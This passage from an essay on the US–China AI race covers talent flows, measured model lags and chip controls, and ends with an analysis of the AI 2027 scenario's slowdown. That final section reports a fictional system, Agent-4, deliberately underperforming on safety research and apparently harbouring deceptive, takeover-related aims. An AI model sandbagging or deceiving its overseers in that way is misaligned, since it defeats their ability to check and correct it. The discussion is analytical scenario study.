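China relies far more than the United States on researchers it educated itself. Multiplying 57% by 69% gives 39%, so nearly all of the 41% who work in China also took their first degree there. Only 13% of all authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of them stayed. They make up about 12 of America's 34 points, so almost two-thirds of its top researchers took their first degree abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the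 United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved in the opposite direction. China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the preceding two years.

### What conference papers miss

Counts of NeurIPS papers cover only published research, and the leading American companies publish little of theirs. A researcher who joins one of them and stops publishing drops out of the count. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and that China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its companies to publish. These effects make China's share of top researchers look larger than it is. The Economist's own count, based on 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 conference, put 37% of the authors in China and 32% in the United States. That is close to Carnegie China's result, but both counts have this weakness because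 they use the same conference.

Google employed more of the authors than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University each employed more. Google may have fallen behind partly because companies now keep more of their work secret.

The counts also give every author the same weight, from a student who ran some of the experiments to the scientist who had the idea. Students make up 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% of the West's, according to figures The Economist took from the data firm Digital Science. MacroPolo found in 2022 that America was still by far the leading destination for roughly the top 2% of researchers.

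Broader counts depend even more on who qualifies as an AI researcher. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites Digital Science's finding that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, relays a report that counted 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015, but describes China as closing in on the United States, not ahead of it.

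### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up the publications and employers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex listed employers or universities for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever worked or studied in China, and 49 had been linked to an American institution at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

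The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026, after DeepSeek had released two more papers. The number of DeepSeek authors had grown to 356, and 53.5% of those with known careers had only Chinese affiliations. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% had ended up in China. The update treats this as a U.S. failure to retain researchers.

That conclusion does not follow, because everyone in the sample wrote papers for a Chinese company. Researchers who trained in America and then joined Google are not in it. The data can show that DeepSeek hired some people with American experience, but not how many such people stayed in America.

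Some of the American links are also doubtful. Zegart and Johnston list authors with ties to Pfizer, a cancer centre in Texas and Creative Commons, an organisation that writes copyright licences. They place 15 of DeepSeek's authors at American institutions in 2025, including one at Boston Children's Hospital. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex sometimes merges different people with the same name, which would make DeepSeek's staff look more international, and more widely cited, than they are. If so, the majority who never left China is larger than Zegart and Johnston found.

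The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 held a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston link two of them to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Michigan. Both findings may be right, since a link can be a short visit rather than a degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and says that a team educated entirely in China built the model.

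An author list is also a poor measure of the size of a research team. Of the 197 people on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked on business and compliance. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, but OpenAI's list includes marketing and design staff. Each company decides whom to credit, so the two lists are weak evidence of which company has more researchers.

### Whether Chinese researchers in America stay

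Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention by following 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors who had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. The margin of error is about seven points. The result fits an older finding by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that through 2018 nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years.

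The ten who left included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. Another founded a start-up, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. A few returnees can therefore matter a great deal, especially if they know how a leading laboratory works.

Sheehan and Zhuang's sample cannot show what younger researchers do. In contrast to their findings, the evidence on younger researchers suggests that more are choosing China. By The Economist's count, 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. A careers official at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that the share of engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about half before the pandemic to about a fifth. The Korean article *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* relays the figure.

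America has therefore mostly kept the Chinese researchers it already had, while fewer new ones are coming. The effect builds slowly, because if 30-year-olds stop arriving, American companies still have the 40-year-olds and may not notice a shortage for years.

### Hiring and travel in 2025 and 2026

Several senior researchers moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him chief AI scientist in December 2025 and has since put him in charge of all its main models. Zhou Hao, who had worked on Google's Gemini, went to Alibaba early in 2026.

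According to the same Korean article, three recruiters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had moved about 30 researchers from America to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Those are only the moves that these recruiters arranged, but even several times as many would be few compared with the thousands of top researchers working in America.

Some recruits don't stay long. According to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*, a senior researcher whom Tencent hired from a Singapore laboratory in February 2026 left within nine months. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* concludes from interviews with founders, recruiters and researchers that talent flows have not simply reversed.

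American companies still depend on people who studied in China. The Economist reports that a leaked staff list from Meta's superintelligence laboratory described half the staff as being from China. Researchers with a first degree from China made up 27% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Economist counted about 35% in 2025, but Carnegie China found a rise of four points over its own 2022 figure. By either count, these researchers make up at least a third of NeurIPS authors at American institutions.

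American policy puts this supply at risk. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. For years, Washington has restricted visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to the Chinese military. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

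China has made it harder for AI staff to leave. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes how Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, moved to Singapore in July 2025. After reports that Meta might buy it, Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred the company's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. The authorities have also advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. Under rules that InfoCom describes, Beijing can stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national industrial or technological security.

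The restrictions on both sides favour China in the short run, because most movement used to be towards America. But they cut China off from a source of knowledge, since Wu, Yao and Yang all learned much of their trade in America. Ma, the Carnegie China author, warns that both countries would lose heavily if people stopped moving between them.

### The three reasons in *Why America Wins*

The AI Futures Project gives three reasons why Chinese talent won't make up for America's advantage in compute. Algorithmic ideas leak, so neither country can get far ahead in them. If there is a gap in algorithms, America is probably ahead. And a shortage of compute limits what additional researchers can achieve. As part of this third reason, the project also argues that America draws on talent from the whole world, which may offset China's larger population and its lead in science and engineering doctorates.

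The point about leaks is strong, at least against the idea that China could take a large lead. Chinese companies publish their methods and release their models, so American companies can copy a Chinese advance within weeks. American companies publish less, so information reaches China less freely, but Chinese companies can still learn from the rival researchers they hire and question, and from the answers that public models give. If ideas leak in both directions, America's global pool of researchers doesn't give it a lasting lead in algorithms either, and compute matters more for both countries.

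Almost two-thirds of America's top researchers come from abroad, which supports the claim that America recruits worldwide. But the counts do not show that America has more top researchers than China. The project said it was unsure who had the advantage, and by 2025 China was ahead at NeurIPS by about 1.2 to one. The Economist calculates that the ratio would reach two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued. The project grants China a two- to fourfold advantage for the sake of argument, so its case does not depend on America having more researchers.

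### Testing the 25-fold claim

The argument therefore depends on how much an advantage of that size speeds up progress. The project's main evidence is its takeoff model, in which a thousand times as many top researchers make progress only 25 times faster because compute stays the same. On this scale, the project says, a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers".

The numbers do not bear that out. The simplest formula with diminishing returns to both inputs is:

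*Research speed = researchers^a × compute^(1 − a)*

With compute fixed, 1,000 times the researchers give 25 times the speed if a is about 0.47. At that value, twice the researchers give 1.4 times the speed, and four times the researchers give 1.9 times. These gains should be compared with what China loses by having fewer chips. Under the same formula, a project with half the compute loses about 31% of its speed, and doubling its researchers would recover nearly all of that loss.

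The project's other evidence, that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, supports its conclusion better. Under the formula, a company that spends efficiently divides its money in proportion to the exponents, so a would be one-seventh, or about 0.14, and extra researchers would add much less. But 1,000 times the researchers would then speed up progress only 2.7 times, far less than 25, so the project's two pieces of evidence do not fit the same formula.

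Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. The formula above assumes an elasticity of one. If it is below one, compute limits research speed no matter how many researchers a project has. If it is above one, enough researchers can replace compute almost entirely. The table shows the research speed of a Chinese project with half the American leader's compute, as a percentage of the leader's speed.

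| Assumption | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers | China's speed with equal researchers | With twice as many | With four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.47, elasticity 1 | 25 times | 69% | 95% | 132% |
| OpenAI's spending split, elasticity 0.5 | 1.2 times | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| OpenAI's spending split, elasticity 1 | 2.7 times | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| OpenAI's spending split, elasticity 1.9 | 25 times | 56% | 65% | 79% |

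China's researchers make up for its missing compute only in the first row. In the other rows, China stays behind even with four times as many researchers, as the project concludes. Only the last row fits both the spending split and the 25-fold result, and it assumes that researchers can substitute fairly well for compute. That assumption is in some tension with the project's description of compute as a tight bottleneck.

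The spending split is the weakest part of the calculation because it includes spending on more than research. If only half of the compute went to research, the ratio would be three to one. At an elasticity of one, a Chinese project with four times the researchers would then reach 84% of the leader's speed. OpenAI might also hire more top researchers if it could find them, in which case its budget would understate the value of an additional researcher.

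Having twice as many AI researchers nationally does not give any one laboratory twice the talent. Frontier companies need hundreds of excellent researchers, not tens of thousands, and a larger pool helps mainly because it contains more exceptional people.

### Whether scarce chips led to better methods

The opposing argument is that a shortage of chips makes researchers more inventive. Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and spending on compute are not enough to meet the challenge from Chinese talent. Brookings argues that neither chips nor subsidies are the core of the competition.

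DeepSeek's papers offer some support. Its V2 model of May 2024 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion at a time. DeepSeek reports that, compared with its previous model, V2 performed much better, cost 42.5% less to train, needed 93.3% less memory to keep track of a text, and had 5.76 times the maximum output on the same hardware. The training saving alone is equivalent to having 1.7 times as many chips, which is about the size of the American leader's advantage in the scenario.

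But DeepSeek measured these savings against its own earlier model, not against the methods American companies were using at the time. Most of those methods are secret, and the companies have published few figures to compare. The papers describe DeepSeek's methods as economical but don't say that a shortage of chips prompted them, and American companies also want to save compute.

Even if scarcity produced better methods, an efficient method helps a company with more chips at least as much. Once DeepSeek had published its design, an American company with ten times the compute could get the same 1.7-fold gain. China would keep an advantage only if American companies were slow to copy such methods. The more plausible benefit is that efficiency lets a Chinese company reach a given level of ability with the chips it has, though it doesn't stop the leader from advancing further. DeepSeek and Moonshot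 both came within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, which suggests that talent, leaks or both can make up for a good deal of the compute shortage.

### When AIs become the researchers

Once AIs can do the work of top researchers, the number of human researchers matters far less. Suppose China has four times as many human researchers as America but half the compute, and America's AIs do as much research as 1,000 times its human staff. China can then run half as many AIs. If America's human staff counts as one unit of research labour, America has 1,001 units in total and China has 504, only four of which come from people.

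The table's first row, the best case for China, would no longer apply, because it treats researchers and compute as independent. Efficient methods would matter more, since a company that gets 5.76 times the output from the same chips can run 5.76 times as many AI researchers. A returning employee could bring the design of an American model to China, but not the chips to run it on.

Before that point, human talent could become more valuable for a time. In the scenario's March 2027, AIs write OpenBrain's code, but its people still choose which experiments to run. A researcher with good judgement who directs a thousand AI programmers is worth more than one who writes the code alone. China's researchers could use this period to shorten the country's lag at the start of the takeoff. But a company needs only a few such people, so the number of researchers in a country would matter less than which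 company the best of them had joined.

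## What lab leaders, officials and forecasters say about the gap

People who build, regulate or study AI have estimated China's lag. Some know things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how many chips a Chinese company has left for research after serving its customers. Most also have something to gain from a large or small gap, so their estimates are worth checking against the measured lag of four to eight months, though that doesn't make the estimates wrong.

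The most detailed outside estimate is *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats. Three others responded to the April 2026 release of DeepSeek V4: *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank; *DeepSeek V4* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology; and *DeepSeek-V4*, a post by the analyst weijinresearch.

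| Who | When | China's lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3–6 months | Shortening |
| DeepSeek | December 2025 | No figure | Apparently widening |
| Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu | January 2026 | No figure | Possibly widening |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | "A matter of months" | Closing |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3–6 months | No view given |
| ChinaTalk | After V4's release | Longer than DeepSeek's figure | Not closed by V4 |
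| CFR | After V4's release | About 7 months | Possibly widening |
| weijinresearch | After V4's release | Up to 6 months | Closing |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "At least several months" | Depends on American policy |
| CAISI, US government | May and July 2026 | About 8, then about 6 months | No trend claimed |
| Elon Musk | June 2026 | 7–10 months to match Claude Fable 5 | No view given |

Musk's figure is converted from a date he gave. The people in the table agree fairly well about the length of the lag but disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking.

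### How Recorded Future reached three to six months

Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, drew on benchmarks, experts' assessments and Arena ratings. An appendix lists the best American and Chinese ratings for each month from January 2024 to March 2025, so anyone can recalculate the lag. R1 was rated 1,357 in January 2025, two months after an American model first passed that rating. By March the best Chinese rating was only five points higher, and the lag had grown to four months.

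This method gives a lag of two months in May 2024, six in November 2024 and two again in January 2025, with an average of about four over the eleven months from May 2024. These figures support the range of three to six months but give little support to the claim that the lag was shortening, because the two low points were equal and each coincided with a strong Chinese release. Insikt Group also compares R1 with the September 2024 preview of o1, which scored two points lower than R1. That comparison gives a lag of four months, although Insikt Group says R1 brought the lag below three.

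The range has held up reasonably well since, but the lag has not shortened as predicted. Of the five matches on Epoch AI's index between May 2025 and July 2026, three had lags of four to just over five months and two had lags of nearly eight.

Recorded Future benefits commercially when clients worry about China, but its analysts warned against exaggerating the threat. They compared the alarm over R1 to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had inaccurate information about Soviet missiles until satellite images corrected it in 1961. China's AI models are easier to inspect than Soviet missiles were because anyone can download most of the leading ones, though outsiders still can't see what companies keep in-house.

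### What DeepSeek admitted

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says V4 Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and concludes that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek could have claimed a smaller lag, since CAISI found one of about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. CAISI found a lag of eight months on the tests it chose itself.

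The admission appears in a paragraph about reasoning, but commentators applied it to the whole model. DeepSeek's other results are consistent with a similar lag on practical work. In the company's internal tests of agent tasks, V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

CFR read DeepSeek's admission as confirmation of a U.S. lead of roughly seven months and saw no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were catching up. ChinaTalk thought the real lag "feels further" than DeepSeek's figure. CAISI's estimate of eight months, published about a week after V4 came out, supports both on the length of the lag. It doesn't support CFR's suggestion that the lead may be widening, and CAISI's next estimate was shorter.

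### The Chinese case for a widening gap

DeepSeek had been gloomier four months earlier. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company wrote that open-weight models were improving but closed ones were improving faster, so the gap between them "appears to be widening". It gave three reasons:

- Most open models used an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) whose cost rises with the square of the text's length. This makes long texts expensive to process and to train on.
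- Open developers spent too little compute on post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.
- Open models were worse at following instructions and at handling unfamiliar situations when they worked as agents.

DeepSeek then presented V3.2 as a remedy for all three, with a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of initial training. DeepSeek stood to benefit from describing a serious problem as it introduced a solution, but independent scores support its warning. On Epoch AI's index, China's deficit grew from about two points in late July 2025 to nearly eight by the end of the year.

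The paper's optimistic claims held up less well. DeepSeek said that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 and that a special version matched Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released weeks earlier. Epoch AI's index put V3.2 level with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The first Chinese model to match GPT-5 came out in March 2026.

The next warnings came at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the proceedings. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said the gap might still be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models. His reason was that most American models are closed. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes him as saying that America "has many models that they have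 not released". On this view, open-weight releases show most of China's capabilities but much less of America's. Six weeks later, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, and ordinary customers had no equally capable model until June.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought American compute might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Qwen, short of chips, uses most of its compute to serve customers.

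These two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese company can spare only a fifth. The American company then has 25 times as much compute for research. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, which suggests that it, like Qwen, was short of chips for its customers.

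Lin's ratios would imply a much longer lag than anyone has measured. Scott Alexander's conversion equates a tenfold to hundredfold compute deficit with a lag of one to four years. Lin may have overestimated the deficit, or Chinese companies may be making up for it with borrowed methods, foreign data centres and efficient engineering. Lin saw some advantage in scarcity, because a company with few chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems together.

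Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that the speakers gave these warnings to lobby Beijing to let them buy powerful American chips. The timing fits, because Washington had recently approved sales of Nvidia's H200 and, according to eWeek, Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases. But Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, which gave Tang a reason to sound confident. The measured gap had also widened in the months before the summit, so the warnings had a factual basis whatever the speakers' motives. They were less accurate as a forecast, since K3 brought the lag back down to 4.4 months in July.

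### The case for a closing gap

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, was the optimist at the summit. He said that whenever someone discovers something new, China can replicate it quickly and often improves on it, as it has in manufacturing and electric cars. He also thought that part of the difference in research came from Chinese companies starting later. OpenAI began working on the relevant problems in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, and the Chinese companies were still building up shared experience.

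Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology made a similar comparison with the internet, which began in America and later produced world-leading Chinese applications such as WeChat. He was more confident about consumer products than about business software.

Recorded Future found evidence of the same fast copying in published methods. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models combined a 2023 efficiency technique from Google with a training technique DeepSeek introduced in 2024. weijinresearch thought DeepSeek had room to improve quickly, because the company called V4 a preview and had left several of its own ideas out of the model.

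These are good arguments for a short lag, but they don't show that it is shrinking. Yao said that once someone has proved that a method works, Chinese teams are confident of mastering it within months. A company that needs a few months to reproduce each advance will stay a few months behind. Yao himself said that to lead, a company has to make some of the advances first, and he named the lack of people willing to take very risky bets as perhaps the main problem. He said Chinese researchers prefer problems that others have already shown to be solvable, and Chinese companies pay too much attention to leaderboards.

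Hassabis drew the same distinction in January 2026, telling CNBC that Chinese developers were only "a matter of months" behind but had produced little frontier innovation, according to investingLive's *China just months behind US AI models, DeepMind CEO says* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he blamed mindset more than talent or hardware, but it changes his claim that China was months behind into a claim that the gap would close within months.

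Hassabis was right that the lag was months long. The forecast in TechCentral.ie's version had not come true six months later, when K3 came out 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index. His estimate of the lag is more credible because Google gains little by praising competitors who give their models away. His claim that China was behind in original research flatters his own laboratory, but Yao and Tang, who have the opposite interest, said the same.

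### OpenAI and American officials

Before R1 appeared, OpenAI told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. In July 2026 a comparison by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, put K3 three and a half to six and a half months behind. The first estimate covered all competitors and the second only one Chinese model, but both fit the measured lags. OpenAI can use a lead to attract customers and investors, and a close race to ask Washington for support, but its figures have been steadier than either motive would suggest.

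American officials can also benefit from either a large gap or a small one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's first DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance, a claim that helps sell American products. A narrow lead helps justify export controls. CAISI's own estimates of eight and then six months are close to what other evaluators found, so they are better evidence than the statements about them.

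### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In an essay published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The essay also describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power.

In the first scenario, Washington acts against chip smuggling, blocks Chinese companies from using foreign data centres and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment. It also helps American companies stop distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China doesn't have something similar until 2029 or 2030.

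In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Washington relaxes its chip controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, about the same as today, and China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. The essay's introduction says that Chinese companies might even overtake America if policymakers do nothing, but the scenario doesn't include this.

Most of Anthropic's evidence is about chips. The essay cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, or ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one in Nvidia's favor. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves and the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Another study cited in the essay estimates that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

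Anthropic does not explain how it converts a chip advantage into a lead in months. One possible method is Alexander's conversion, which turns an elevenfold advantage into a lead of 12 to 25 months, almost exactly Anthropic's range. Halving that to allow for shared algorithms gives 6 to 12 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore also require America to stop most of the borrowing. Ending distillation would help, but Chinese companies would still learn from published research and people they hire.

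The evidence that loopholes exist is strong. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because the law covers chip sales but not remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May. These cases mean that Chinese companies reached their present position with more compute than official chip sales account for, so losing the extra compute would hurt them more.

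Like *AI 2027*, the essay predicts that an advantage in chips will become an advantage in algorithms as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who blame export controls for their shortage of compute. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge".

Tighter controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost the company little, since it does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic also benefits if readers believe that America's lead is real but easily lost. Its estimate of the present lag was correct but so broad that it could hardly have been wrong. Nobody can check the 2028 figures yet, but the smaller one is the safer forecast because it assumes only that recent conditions continue, while the larger one assumes that two difficult policies work.

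### Forecasts of when China might lead

At the Beijing summit, the moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao said the probability was "quite high" but gave no number. Lin, when pressed for one, said 20% and called that very optimistic. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", so his real estimate may have been lower. Lin is an engineer who has to find chips for Qwen, so he is well placed to judge the obstacles, but he was answering quickly on stage rather than giving a worked-out forecast.

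Recorded Future also considers China "unlikely" to sustainably surpass American AI leadership by 2030. Its report says it uses such words in line with the American intelligence agencies' standard, which defines "unlikely" as a chance of 20% to 45%. Recorded Future argues that China probably won't have its own EUV machines by 2030, and that even if China did, it couldn't increase production fast enough to meet demand. Recorded Future expects the gap in compute to keep widening.

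Lin's forecast was therefore at or below the bottom of that range, even though his question set a lower bar, because one Chinese company could take the lead in models while America stayed ahead in investment, chips and talent. Neither forecast can be checked before the end of the decade. Their dates also overlap with the period when the AI Futures Project concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI has not sped up its own development by then.

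In June 2026 Musk wrote that China would "Probably" have a model in the class of Claude Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026). Musk's date implies a lag of about seven to ten months from Fable 5's release, or ten to 13 months from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. Tang's reply implies a lag of less than seven months from Fable 5's release.

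Tang had a commercial interest in his forecast, since Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2, but the forecast was plausible. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and scored less than three points below it on Epoch AI's index, so a successor that improved on K3 by half as much as K3 improved on K2.6 would reach Fable 5's level. scaling01's trend lines for Moonshot and Zhipu reached Mythos Preview's slightly higher level in late December 2026, which fits Tang's forecast. The line for China as a whole reached it in March 2027, which fits Musk's.

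## How the safety slowdown depends on America's lead

In *AI 2027*, China's lag matters most in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using its best AI system. The two-month lag is the main argument against stopping. In the ending where OpenBrain stops anyway, it loses its lead by December and regains one mainly by taking over its American rivals' chips.

### The vote in October 2027

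The evidence against Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, is circumstantial. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when noise is added to them, which suggests that Agent-4 has been doing that research badly on purpose. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect themes of deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated tasks, but these probes give false alarms.

The safety researchers ask the Oversight Committee, which company leaders and government officials jointly run, to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Less worried researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full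 speed with more safety training and closer monitoring.

In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome. China's lag is the same in both endings. The majority for slowing down is responding to public anger and to its own fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. The summary of AI 2027 adds that committee members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow the research down.

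### How the lead disappears and returns

After the vote, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, increasing its safety expertise about fivefold. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them contradicting each other and shuts the system down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers would notice if it started plotting.

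| Month | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Gives up Agent-4, with a multiplier of 70, for Safer-1, with a multiplier of 20 | Two months behind |
| November | Share of world compute rises from 20% to 50% | Has 10% of world compute |
| December | Level with DeepCent | American cyberattacks slow its progress by about 25% |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 roughly matches October's Agent-4 and is aligned | Suspects that its own model is misaligned, but keeps going |
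| February | Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 | Multiplier of 150, with progress slowed by 40% |
| April | Safer-4 is superintelligent | "Hot on their tails" |

OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so Safer-1's multiplier of 20 matches roughly the end of July. OpenBrain loses about two and a half months of progress by switching to Safer-1, slightly more than its whole lead.

OpenBrain's new lead over DeepCent in February is only about a week. Safer-2's multiplier in January is about 70, since it matches Agent-4. If OpenBrain's multiplier grows from 70 to 200 in a month at a constant percentage rate, it passes DeepCent's 150 about eight days before it reaches 200.

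The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. By then some of OpenBrain's safety researchers are begging for more time, because people can no longer check the AI systems' work themselves. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close, so the size of America's lead limits how long the slowdown lasts.

### How much time a lag gives

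In August, DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June, two months before OpenBrain reached a multiplier of 25. At half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would take about four months and reach 25 in December. If OpenBrain had stopped in August and done only safety work, DeepCent would not have caught up until December.

*Time for safety work = DeepCent's lag × (time DeepCent needs ÷ time OpenBrain needed)*

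It is doubtful that DeepCent moves at only half OpenBrain's pace. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent's multiplier takes six months to go from 10 in August to 150 in February. In the race ending, OpenBrain's multiplier is 70 in October and about 250 in November, so it goes from 10 to 150 in roughly four and a half months. DeepCent therefore moves at about three-quarters of OpenBrain's pace, even with American cyberattacks slowing it. That also fits the race ending's three-month lag in November better than half pace does. AI 2027 calls its multipliers "highly uncertain estimates", so the table below gives a range from three-quarters pace to half pace.

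The table assumes that OpenBrain stops in October 2027 and that DeepCent does not slow down and keeps the same relative pace. It leaves out theft, sabotage and the compute merger. The third column shows an ideal case in which safety work does not reduce OpenBrain's AI capabilities. In the last column, OpenBrain drops back two and a half months, as it does with Safer-1.

| DeepCent's lag in October | DeepCent's multiplier | Time until DeepCent draws level if OpenBrain loses no ability | Time if OpenBrain drops back to Safer-1 |
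|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | None | None, DeepCent leads at once |
| 2 months | 25 | 3–4 months | None, DeepCent leads slightly |
| 6 months | About 5 | 8–12 months | 5–7 months |
| 12 months | Between 1.5 and 4 | 16–24 months | 13–19 months |

OpenBrain needs about three months, from October to January, to build an aligned model as capable as the one it gave up. If it started with no lead, China would be ahead for that whole time. A two-month lead would be just about enough if the safety work didn't reduce capability, but it isn't enough to make up for the drop to Safer-1. In the scenario, the two sides are level in December and not earlier, which is possible because Safer-1 keeps improving after its release.

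With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could complete the three-month slowdown without the merger and still have two to four months to spare. With a year's lead, safety work could take four to six times as long as it does in the story. The extra time matters because three months is a very optimistic schedule for a problem that nobody has solved.

Chinese models were four to eight months behind in 2026 on most tests. Assuming a drop of the same size, the method gives two to eleven months for safety work. That range is only a rough guide, because the drop comes from the scenario and several companies share the real American lead.

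### Why the slowdown needs the compute merger

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies. The companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has about 50% of the world's AI compute. America has about another 20%, but it is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

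OpenBrain needs these chips because transparency slows its research. Suppose both sides can run a system as capable as Agent-4, but OpenBrain refuses to. With equal compute, OpenBrain would do research at 20/70, or 29%, of DeepCent's speed. If research speed rises in proportion to compute, OpenBrain needs 3.5 times DeepCent's compute to keep up.

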